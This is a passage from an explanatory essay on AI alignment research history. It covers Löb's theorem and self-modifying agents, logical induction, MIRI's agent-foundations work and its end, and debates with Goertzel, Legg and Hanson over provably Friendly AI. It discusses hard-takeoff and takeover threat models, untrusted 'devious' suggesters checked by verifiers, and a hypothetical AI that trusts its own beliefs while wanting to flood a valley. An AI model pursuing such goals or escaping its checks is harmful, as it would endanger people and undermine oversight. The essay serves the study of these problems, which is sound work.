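This difference makes a safer kind of trust possible. Suppose a theory proves that the water will never overtop the dam, but it will on day 412. If a computer could in principle simulate the dam, the theory can also prove each step of the calculation up to day 412, including that the water overtops the dam, and so it contradicts itself. An AI that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can therefore believe the theory's proofs that something will never happen, without having to believe its proofs that something will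 eventually happen.

Fallenstein and Soares get this limited trust from an endless sequence of theories devised by Fallenstein. Each theory proves only true statements and supports the "never" claims of the next. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that the Consistency Waterfall, a repair of Marcello's Waterfall along these lines, avoids the procrastination paradox.

Such a sequence exists, although Löb's theorem may seem to forbid it because each theory proves the consistency of one that is not obviously weaker. One construction starts by numbering all the possible proofs in ZFC. Theory n consists of arithmetic and the axiom that, if k is the number of the first proof that ends in a contradiction, then k − n levels of consistency claims about arithmetic are true. The first level is that arithmetic is consistent, the second is that it remains consistent with the first claim added,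 and so on.

Almost every mathematician expects that there is no such k, so the axiom is true but has no effect. The theory cannot prove that k does not exist, however, and has to consider both cases:

- If k exists, it is larger than n, because the theory can check the proofs up to n one by one. There is then at least one level to spare. The next theory needs one level fewer, so it is consistent.
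- If k does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything in the next theory's axioms, so that theory is consistent as well.

Either way the next theory is consistent, so the agent can trust that theory's claims that something never happens. The sequence in effect counts down from a number that probably does not exist.

The drawback is that the agent can trust its successor to avoid something but not to get something done. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to recover part of this missing trust. They let the agent receive some utility at every step and give later steps less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. Everything after a distant enough step is then worth almost nothing. A comparison between two plans becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time, with an allowance for the remainder, and a single counterexample could refute it. Such an agent can justify an indefinite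 series of rewrites. It also has a reason to press the button soon, because pressing it later is worth less.

Another remedy in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. In the dam example, the AI would act only on a proof that the water stays below the top for the next κ days. If κ is above zero and the successor's theory proves a statement about κ, the AI may accept the same statement about κ − 1.

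Suppose B takes over tomorrow. B will act only if it can prove the dam safe for κ days from then. The AI can conclude that the dam is safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today makes κ days, which is what the AI needed to prove, so it can approve B. B can approve its own successor in the same way. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement the AI accepts is slightly weaker than the one B proves. Since the proof works for every value of κ, the dam is safe for any number of days.

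An agent of this kind also presses the button. Its goal is now to have the button pressed within κ steps, and its proof has to cover the case where κ is zero. In that case it may not trust any other agent, so it must press the button itself. However, designers have to restate each goal so that it loses exactly one step whenever one agent hands over to another. This is easy for a goal like keeping a dam safe every day, but much harder for a goal that depends on the overall outcome of a long plan.

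### Untrusted suggestions and a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Soares also brought the agent closer to something an engineer might build. Their agent has a clever component, the suggester, which nobody fully trusts, and a simple verifier. The suggester proposes an action a and supplies a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback)

where EU is expected utility and o is what the agent has just observed. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the fallback, which could be to do nothing. The suggester can be as devious as it likes. If the theory is sound and EU is the right measure, the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

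To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's, and that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback. The agent can sometimes prove the first part, depending on the situation. The second part needs the general trust that Löb's theorem rules out. If the agent adopted that trust as an axiom, its theory would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem. It also can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better, because it can't rule out that its present software is inconsistent and would by luck approve an ideal plan.

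In January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares published a technical report on Vingean reflection. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), it deals with how the first agent in an intelligence explosion reasons about its future versions, which is one part of keeping the explosion in line with human interests.

Later that year Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which put some of these ideas into working software. They wrote a tool for HOL4, a proof assistant like Lean that is based on higher-order logic. Given a statement φ, the tool produces a machine-checked theorem that if higher-order logic proves φ, then φ is true. It avoids Löb's theorem by assuming that there is an infinite set too large for the system itself to construct. With this assumption, HOL4 can build a mathematical model of the original system and show that everything the system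 proves is true in the model. This is the step from T0 to T1 in the chain above. To support a version of polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume an endless series of ever larger sets.

The tool shows that a computer can carry out the trust arguments in full detail, but only under stronger assumptions. It is not an AI and does not choose actions. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three reviews of the work. One reviewer could not tell whether the paper presented polymorphism as a new idea, and MIRI replied that it had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the proof assistant. Kumar later joined DeepMind. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview with him, explains that such technical problems can mostly be separated from deciding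 what is morally right.

### Whether an AI needs to trust itself

Critics at the time thought that an AI could avoid the obstacle by requiring a direct proof that each change is safe, without ever having to prove that its whole theory is sound. It would reject some safe changes because it could not find proofs for them, but it could choose changes that are easy to reason about, as chip designers do.

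This is right for many changes. Suppose the dam AI replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one. If it proves that both return the same result for every list, and that nothing else depends on their speed, it has proved that the gates will move exactly as before without needing to trust the reasoning that controls them.

Direct proof can also protect a dam whose AI changes more deeply. Engineers could add an interlock that opens the gates whenever the water comes within a metre of the top. They could sort the dam's possible states into a few hundred classes, list every transition that might occur between classes, and have a computer check that none leads to a flood. Because the list is complete, the check covers whatever the AI decides, as long as the AI cannot alter the interlock.

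Defenders of MIRI's work replied that they had started by demanding a proof for every change. The difficulty arises when an AI changes the reasoning that picks its actions and no interlock makes those actions harmless, because the new program may do things the old one could not foresee. The natural proof that such a successor is safe is that it will only do what it has proved safe, so the old program must again trust the new one's proofs. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein added that a rewrite the AI makes early on would still have to give the intended results after the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, which nobody can simulate beforehand.

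So the dispute depends largely on whether designers can express safety as a condition that a simple, permanent checker can enforce. They can do this for a dam, but nobody has written such a condition for "do not harm people", and the checker would have to withstand an AI far more capable than its designers. The obstacle matters most in the cases Yudkowsky thought most dangerous, but it does not show that every self-modifying program needs to trust itself.

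The idea of a direct proof for each change is still current. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and modify themselves be required to supply a proof with each change, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Amin thinks progress in verification and large language models makes this worth trying. If people keep the proof checker fixed, the program never has to prove that the checker's axioms are sound, because people, not the program, decide to trust them.

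Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that an AI needed to prove its modifications safe. He suggested using a tool from probability theory, the martingale. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures the AI's condition, where 0 is an unrecoverable catastrophe, and the AI makes only modifications that do not lower the expected score. If the score starts at 0.99, its expected value remains at least 0.99 however many modifications follow. Because the score cannot exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is also at least 99%. A modification may carry some risk, as long as a possible gain offsets the risk.

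Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem without showing how to find such a score or keep it from falling. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can suggest a solution, such as letting the AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks. Yudkowsky could not see where the initial guarantees would come from, because a statistical test stops being reliable whenever the context changes. The martingale is no worse than proof in this respect, since someone has to justify the axioms and the definition of the goal in a proof, just as someone has to justify the score.

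People also seem to manage without proving that their own reasoning is sound. In the interview, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser imagined a man who feels sure he could modify himself many times and keep his values if he had enough time to think about each step. Fallenstein answered that people have never changed themselves nearly that much, since even a drastic change of opinion doesn't change the brain's design. Evolution made only fairly small changes to that design over the last five million years. Fallenstein thought the man was probably wrong, and that if he did succeed, he would do it by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

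This reply weakens the example of human beings but does not show that formal proof is the only alternative. Fallenstein, however, called formal proof the only known way to reach extreme confidence about situations too different to simulate.

### From ideal agents to real ones

The theorems are about agents with exact descriptions of their situation and no practical limit on the search for proofs. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent makes one observation and takes one action, and a single function contains nearly everything it knows about the world. The agent has a definition of this function but never has to calculate its value. The theorems establish with certainty that such agents face the Löbian obstacle if they use the same theory and argue in the way described, and that the remedies work within their limits. No amount of testing could have shown either result. For example,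 an agent that failed to approve a copy of itself after a year of searching might have succeeded the next day.

Yudkowsky said in the 2013 post that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by comparing the problem to chess, arguing that a method for perfect play on an infinitely fast computer is a long way from Deep Blue, but that someone who can't supply even that method does not yet understand the problem well enough to build Deep Blue. He admitted that he could not be sure the same held for self-modifying AI.

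A commenter replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. The commenter expected the first AGI to consist of many specialised parts, like a human mind, and wanted to wait until experiments had narrowed the possibilities. Yudkowsky answered that researchers do not have to guess the right design, because ideas developed for one program often carry over to others. This is true of research in general, but it doesn't show whether these particular ideas will carry over. Fallenstein hoped only that the ideas would lead to further insights, and chose to start early because there might be too little time once people understood how AGI would work.

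Fallenstein expected a real AI to use probability to reason about most things and logic to reason about its own code, rather than to prove that its actions would turn out well. It might prove, for example, that its image-processing routine always finishes within a certain time. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly. Fallenstein expected future AIs to cope with this, partly because designers could build them so that their intuitions about code translate easily into proofs.

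The question of how much a real AI would resemble these agents came up again in 2016, when a reviewer took MIRI to believe that practical ways of reasoning reliably would be "meaningfully analogous" to logic and so meet the same obstacles. In a reply that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. This makes the research relevant to more kinds of AI, but widens the gap between the theorems and any particular system.

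Probabilistic reasoning creates another difficulty. The verifier can accept a valid proof from a suggester it does not trust, because the proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. But new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable, so a suggester could make a bad action look good by leaving out the evidence against it. The 2013 paper offered only a crude extension to probability and left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty. It also left open what an agent with limited computing power should aim for, since such an agent can't find the best action and may settle for too little if it accepts any action that is good enough.

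Löb's theorem may be less of a problem for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to them, though he did not show that they would tile.

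## Logical induction and trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities only has to find its successor's conclusions likely, not prove them true. But it then needs probabilities for statements about programs and proofs, including statements about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes problems there too. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can define its own truth. If one could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true.

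### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Paul Christiano came to a MIRI workshop with the idea that a language might be able to describe its own probabilities. He worked it out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

They considered a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, where the language has a symbol for P itself. P obeys the usual rules, for instance that P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). It also obeys a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

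if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If P(φ) is 0.7, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. P doesn't have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

This slight imprecision is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5":

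- If P(G) were 0.3, P would be certain that P(G) is between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.7, P would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, P is certain that P(G) is extremely close to 0.5, but not on which side. It can give a 50% chance to "just below", and therefore to G, without any contradiction.

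The inequalities in the condition must be strict. A commenter on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version whose condition is a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) is 0.5, then setting both a and b to 0.5 satisfies that condition, and P would have to assign probability 1 to the impossible claim that P(φ) lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.5.

Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists, but no program can compute it. Anyone who had such a program could use it to produce a list of axioms that settles every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's results rule that out. P also describes the beliefs of a reasoner that has finished thinking, but an AI that must decide today whether to build a successor needs to know what to believe before it has finished.

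### Beliefs as market prices

Three years later, five MIRI researchers published a method that a computer could in principle run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the results of calculations. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The basic facts of arithmetic imply this, and under the laws of probability, no one can be less sure of a conclusion than of the facts that imply it. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

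Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is P_n(φ), and a price of 75 cents means the reasoner thinks φ is 75% likely. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n it might list everything Peano arithmetic can prove in n characters or fewer.

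A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price reaches 50 cents.

To value a trader's holdings before everything has been settled, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of calling sentences true or false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. If W is one of these and T_i is the trade on day i, the trader's net worth on day n is

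W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n)

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the truth assignments still open on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this roughly as a ban on unbounded profits for anyone with "finite risk tolerance".

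Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and every later purchase earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so a logical inductor's price can't stay at 50 cents. Traders can also make money without knowing what a sentence means. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents. The pair is worth at least $1, even if nobody ever settles which sentence is true.

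### Pricing a digit of pi

Suppose the market has to price ten sentences, from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", about a digit of π too far out for anyone to compute in time. Suppose also that the deductive process has already published that exactly one of them is true.

| Prices | What a trader can do | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents on every digit | Sell one share of each for $5, then pay out $1 | $4, whatever the digit is |
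| 15 cents on 7, with 85 cents spread over the rest | Sell "7" on one distant digit after another | About 5 cents a share on average |
| 10 cents on every digit | Nothing | None on average |

In the second case, no single digit could show that the price was wrong, so the trader needs a long series of them. If it sells "7" at 15 cents on 1,000 different digits, it receives $150 and pays out about $100. It can limit its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle each share before selling the next. If the market made this mistake on infinitely many digits, the trader's profit would have no limit, so the price has to approach 10 cents for later digits. Once the deductive process computes a digit, the price of "7" for that digit goes to $1 or to zero.

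This result assumes that sevens make up a tenth of the digits in the series, and that no efficient trader can pick out a subset of digits in which sevens are more or less common. If an efficient shortcut for predicting the digits exists, some trader will use it and the prices will come to reflect it.

Logical inductors can also predict claims correctly before those claims are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Running it for long enough confirms this for any single input, but no proof covers all inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that on day n a logical inductor's price for the claim that the nth input gives one of these outputs approaches $1 as n increases, however long the program would take on that input. They compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

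Hardy's trust in that story is closer to testing than to proof, because he generalises from the cases he has checked. By the theorem, if the pattern holds for every input, a logical inductor will eventually come to expect it.

### How the algorithm defeats every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues built a logical inductor from three parts. A budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars, whichever of the remaining possibilities is true. A trading firm adds together the orders from a list of all efficient traders, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). A market maker then sets the day's prices based on the firm's strategy.

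If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it would collect a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 in total on all the others. But the market maker chooses prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, which adds up to no more than $1 over all days. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

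Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A rule could raise the price of every share the firm wants to buy and lower the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, there is some set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. The market maker searches for a close approximation to these prices.

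Continuity also avoids the liar paradox. Consider a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's price on day n will be below 80 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their orders. If their orders change gradually with the price, some price does. As n increases, the day-n price of the corresponding sentence approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The 2013 reflection principle left P with the same kind of uncertainty.

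### Trusting one's later beliefs

The result that bears most directly on self-modification is the self-trust theorem. Roughly, it is

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If a logical inductor is given the information that it will later assign a sentence φ a probability above p, it assigns φ a probability of about p or more now. For example, it might currently assign φ a probability of 30%, but at least about 95% on the assumption that another year of calculation will raise its estimate above 95%.

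The exact theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ_n, a later day f(n) for each day n, and probabilities p_n:

E_n[1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n × E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)]

E_n is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is p_n or less, and climbs steadily to 1 as the probability rises slightly above p_n. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right vanishes as n grows.

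The theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff in place of the gradual climb. Suppose φ_n is equivalent to "on day f(n) my probability for φ_n will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ_n is false, so the logical inductor should disagree with that later probability. The gradual version allows this disagreement and still lets the inductor trust its later beliefs about ordinary sentences.

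In the dam example, the engineer's argument for approving the successor needed the premise that everything the theory T proves is true, which Löb's theorem kept the AI from proving in T. The self-trust theorem replaces this premise with a weaker one, that a statement the reasoner will later consider likely is about as likely as the reasoner will then think. The reasoner doesn't have to prove this itself, since Garrabrant and colleagues proved it from outside, as a fact about the reasoner's prices.

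A logical inductor can also trust theories that a proof-based agent could not. If it starts from Peano arithmetic, it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to there being no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for stronger theories such as ZFC, if they are consistent. In the chain of weaker theories, by contrast, each agent could trust only agents with weaker theories than its own.

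### What a certificate would still need

Suppose the AI that runs the dam and its proposed successor both use logical inductors. The first problem for an engineer who wanted to certify them is that the theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, not by which day it will happen. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with random numbers, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit a market only over an infinite number of days.

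There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a formula took any theorem and any margin and gave a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Someone could then take any sentence and search for a proof of it, while also searching for a day when its price was still too low after the deadline for some margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1. This would be a general method for deciding which sentences are provable, and no such method exists.

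The algorithm is also extremely slow. The market maker goes through possible lists of prices one by one, and for each list it checks every combination of true and false among the sentences the firm is trading. With 100 sentences, that is 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues write of its "abysmal runtime" and say they did not intend it for practical use. They hoped it would serve as an ideal that designers could relate their approximations to, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. They say it is an empirical question whether a cut-down version with simple traders would reason well, so even this use of the theory would rely on tests.

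A more basic limitation is that the self-trust theorem concerns beliefs, not goals. An AI that wanted to flood the valley could use the same algorithm, and would have equally good reason to trust its later beliefs about how to do it. The algorithm does not select actions, or even the questions to be considered. The theorem also covers only later prices in the same market. If the successor's prices come from a different program, the AI needs some other reason to trust them.

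Even if the successor had the right goal, accurate probabilities, and near certainty that each action was safe, the small risks could still add up. Yudkowsky wanted a proof to avoid this.

The AI could instead estimate the probability of a single claim, that its successor will never flood the valley. If the claim is about a mathematical model of the dam and has no proof, a logical inductor's probability for it settles below 1. A probability that settled at 99.9% might well be good enough, but the theorems do not establish that it will settle that high, or that a high probability on any particular day will last.

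### The institute stops funding the work

Between 2017 and 2020 the institute put most of its effort into more engineering-heavy alignment research. According to MIRI (2024), it began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. MIRI announced in a newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and worked on problems like these, had left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had originally sponsored the team, but AI was advancing quickly and they came to doubt that such work would yield significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that the institute had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

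The institute's reason was a lack of time. It did not conclude that tests were good enough, or that nobody could ever prove the theorem it had wanted. It now campaigns for governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, which is consistent with believing that a proof is necessary and that nobody will have one soon.

A critic could draw a different lesson from the institute's work on these problems, which lasted about a decade and didn't produce a method that anyone could apply to a real AI. That counts against the hope that proof is attainable, at least for a small group of researchers, though it isn't evidence that tests suffice. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee defended the team as "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas have become basic to how people discuss agency. The ideas may well have had that influence, but this doesn't show that they brought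 anyone closer to certifying a machine.

### Tiling research since 2024

Demski kept working on tiling, funded by grants and donations. *Seeking Collaborators* lists several uses for the results, which might show when an AI will want to preserve its safety-relevant properties, when people can justifiably trust an AI, and whether an AI will choose to interfere with human decisions. Tiling can also be used to check theories of rational choice.

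That last use involves reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining its own decision method, it would choose to keep it and pass it on. Some agents that seem sensible are not reflectively consistent. Suppose a reliable predictor will toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor will give the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After tails, paying just costs $10, so an agent that goes by its latest information refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become one that pays.

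Updateless decision theory avoids this by having the agent follow whichever policy looks best according to its original beliefs. Such an agent pays after tails and has no reason to rewrite itself. In an idealised case, it would also want a successor that decides in the same way, because it already follows the policy it ranks highest and no successor can offer a better one. Demski and colleagues studied several versions of the theory and sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

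This simple argument assumes that the agent can work out where each policy leads, but a limited agent cannot do this when its successor is smarter than it is.

Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026) described a further weakness: the earlier paper had treated self-modification as a separate class of actions, with known and certain effects. Its sequel, "Communication & Trust" (2025), assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent has to estimate. This is more realistic, because the dam AI might overload the power supply by running the pumps and so damage its own memory, although nobody would have classed running the pumps as self-modification. Demski considers the sequel an incremental improvement.

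He now places most of his hope in a theory of concepts by another researcher, Sam Eisenstat. He thinks a better understanding of concepts might let researchers define alignment, or an AI's willingness to accept correction, in a way that still applies after the AI's picture of the world changes. Yudkowsky's AI needed a definition like this to find old ladies in whatever model of the world it later developed.

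Through MATS, a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors, Demski has also proposed a project on trust between people and machines. The MATS page *Abram Demski* describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. The question is when one should trust the other. According to a later version of the page, the work should, if it goes well, produce advice for engineers, including those who build language models.

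The self-trust theorem does not answer this question, because the AI's beliefs are not our own future beliefs. People could come to trust the AI as Hardy does Ramanujan, by checking its claims and relying on it more as they turn out to be right. This works for claims that somebody eventually settles, but much less well for a claim such as "people would approve of this future if they understood it", which may never be settled, or may be settled only after the AI has acted. An AI could be right about every theorem we check and still be wrong about what people would approve of. To rely on its record for such claims, we would need a reason to think that they are like the ones we had checked.

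## Goertzel, Legg and other critics on whether such a proof can be had

While the institute was looking for a proof of Friendliness, several people who shared its worries about AGI told it the search was a mistake. Some doubted that anyone could find such a proof, at least before somebody else built an AGI without one. Others thought an AGI would still be dangerous even if its makers had proved it Friendly.

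In 2008 the institute helped Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, fund the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010 he was only an adviser. When he blogged about his AGI work that year, readers told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped he would fail.

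### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010) replied in October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" for the claim that working towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but thought the Scary Idea was a much stronger claim. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he constructed one himself. This argument has four premises, listed in the full text republished by the technology-ethics institute IEET.

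| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
| Human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them. | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and seem fairly robust |
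| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, which would happen somewhat gradually |
| Unless a hard takeoff starts from a "provably Friendly" design, the resulting AGI will very probably not respect people's right to exist. | Unknown, and dependent on features of AGI that experiments with early systems would reveal |

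Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. But proof appears only in the premise about "provably Friendly" designs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The premise about random minds can't support the conclusion, because nobody proposes to build a random mind. People might design an AGI carefully and test it for years without proving anything, and anyone making the argument has to show that nearly all such designs would fail too.

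Goertzel had put this objection to Anna Salamon of the institute when she gave a guest lecture to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University. He described the episode in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. Goertzel wanted to build an AGI with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully as part of society. By his account, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and it was better to be safe than sorry. He was right that this is a much weaker claim. A small risk to everyone alive is a good reason to want more than friendly-looking goals, but it doesn't show that only a proof would be enough.

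Muehlhauser largely conceded. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise them. In a new paper, he and Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would do enormous good, claims that Goertzel found almost obvious.

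One reader of the dialogue thought the missing argument was simple: a hard takeoff makes the AI all-powerful, its goals become fixed once it understands itself, and the results are horrible unless those goals include everything that matters to people. If this is right, the makers must give the AI the right goals. The argument leaves open how they could know that they had done so, and whether they could know it without a proof.

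### What "provably" could mean

Goertzel complained that people who demanded a proof rarely said what they meant by one. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions. He suggested that an AGI might count as provably safe if its safety followed from mathematics together with assumptions that "some responsible party" found reasonable. He then asked whether this party would be the great majority of scientists or the institute itself. The answer matters because the assumptions would include a definition of what is good for people.

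He also doubted that anyone could find such a proof. A proof about a real computer would have to assume laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody knows how to define "safety" precisely enough to use in a theorem, because people know their own values largely through habit, empathy and particular experiences, not as statements they could write down. He expected an AGI to learn those values best by dealing with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. He also suspected that a general intelligence with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

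Unpredictable behaviour rules out a proof of Friendliness only if the AI's goals are unpredictable too. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could still establish what its goal was. The goals of a system like OpenCog, whose behaviour emerges partly from many interacting processes, may well be unpredictable, but this is not obviously true of every design.

Goertzel did not think the theorem itself was impossible to prove. He had sketched a self-modifying design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals, and he considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published. But it would need far too much computing power to be practical. The Gödel machine and the logical inductor have the same drawback, which so far supports his view. The lack of an exact goal is a more serious problem, because a faster computer would not solve it.

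The economist Robin Hanson was also sceptical. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he considered a single machine in a basement that takes over the world within a month. Even then, he wrote, the chance that its creators could greatly constrain it with a provably friendly design "seems remote", and more remote still for a small team working in secret. Hanson also had less reason to want such a design, because he thought it acceptable for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

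### Learning from early AGIs

Goertzel proposed starting with modest systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers, video game characters and assistants for scientists. Researchers would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and would develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a sudden takeoff. He also considered the harm of delay, since people die every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure.

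Goertzel's plan includes a theory of AGI ethics but puts it after the experiments. This order makes sense if early systems are safe to experiment on, but he acknowledged that believers in the Scary Idea would deny that they are. The harder step comes at the end, when people have to judge whether a theory based on weak systems also holds for a superhuman one. In 2026 evaluators were studying real AI systems much as he had proposed, but they still relied mainly on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

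### Whether the careful group would come first

In 2008 Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more practical objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post about his change of mind. Legg understood the institute's plan to be to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would build one first.

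Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI research was AGI research that had ruled out unstable designs, and that Friendliness could not be added to an AGI as a module. Legg answered that a small group was therefore attempting an even harder problem than its many competitors, with fewer methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. One reply quoted Legg's remark that the group would probably not be first and finished it with "then we're all doomed."

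Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan unless you knew it led somewhere good. Legg still preferred a first superintelligent machine that would "only probably" kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible because he thought it was likely to be the one that mattered. A further reply to him treated any plan with a known chance of success, even 1%, as a design for Friendly AI. On this view, a plan with a 1% chance was "provably" safe with a probability of 1%, and people should use it if they otherwise faced a 99.9% chance of doom.

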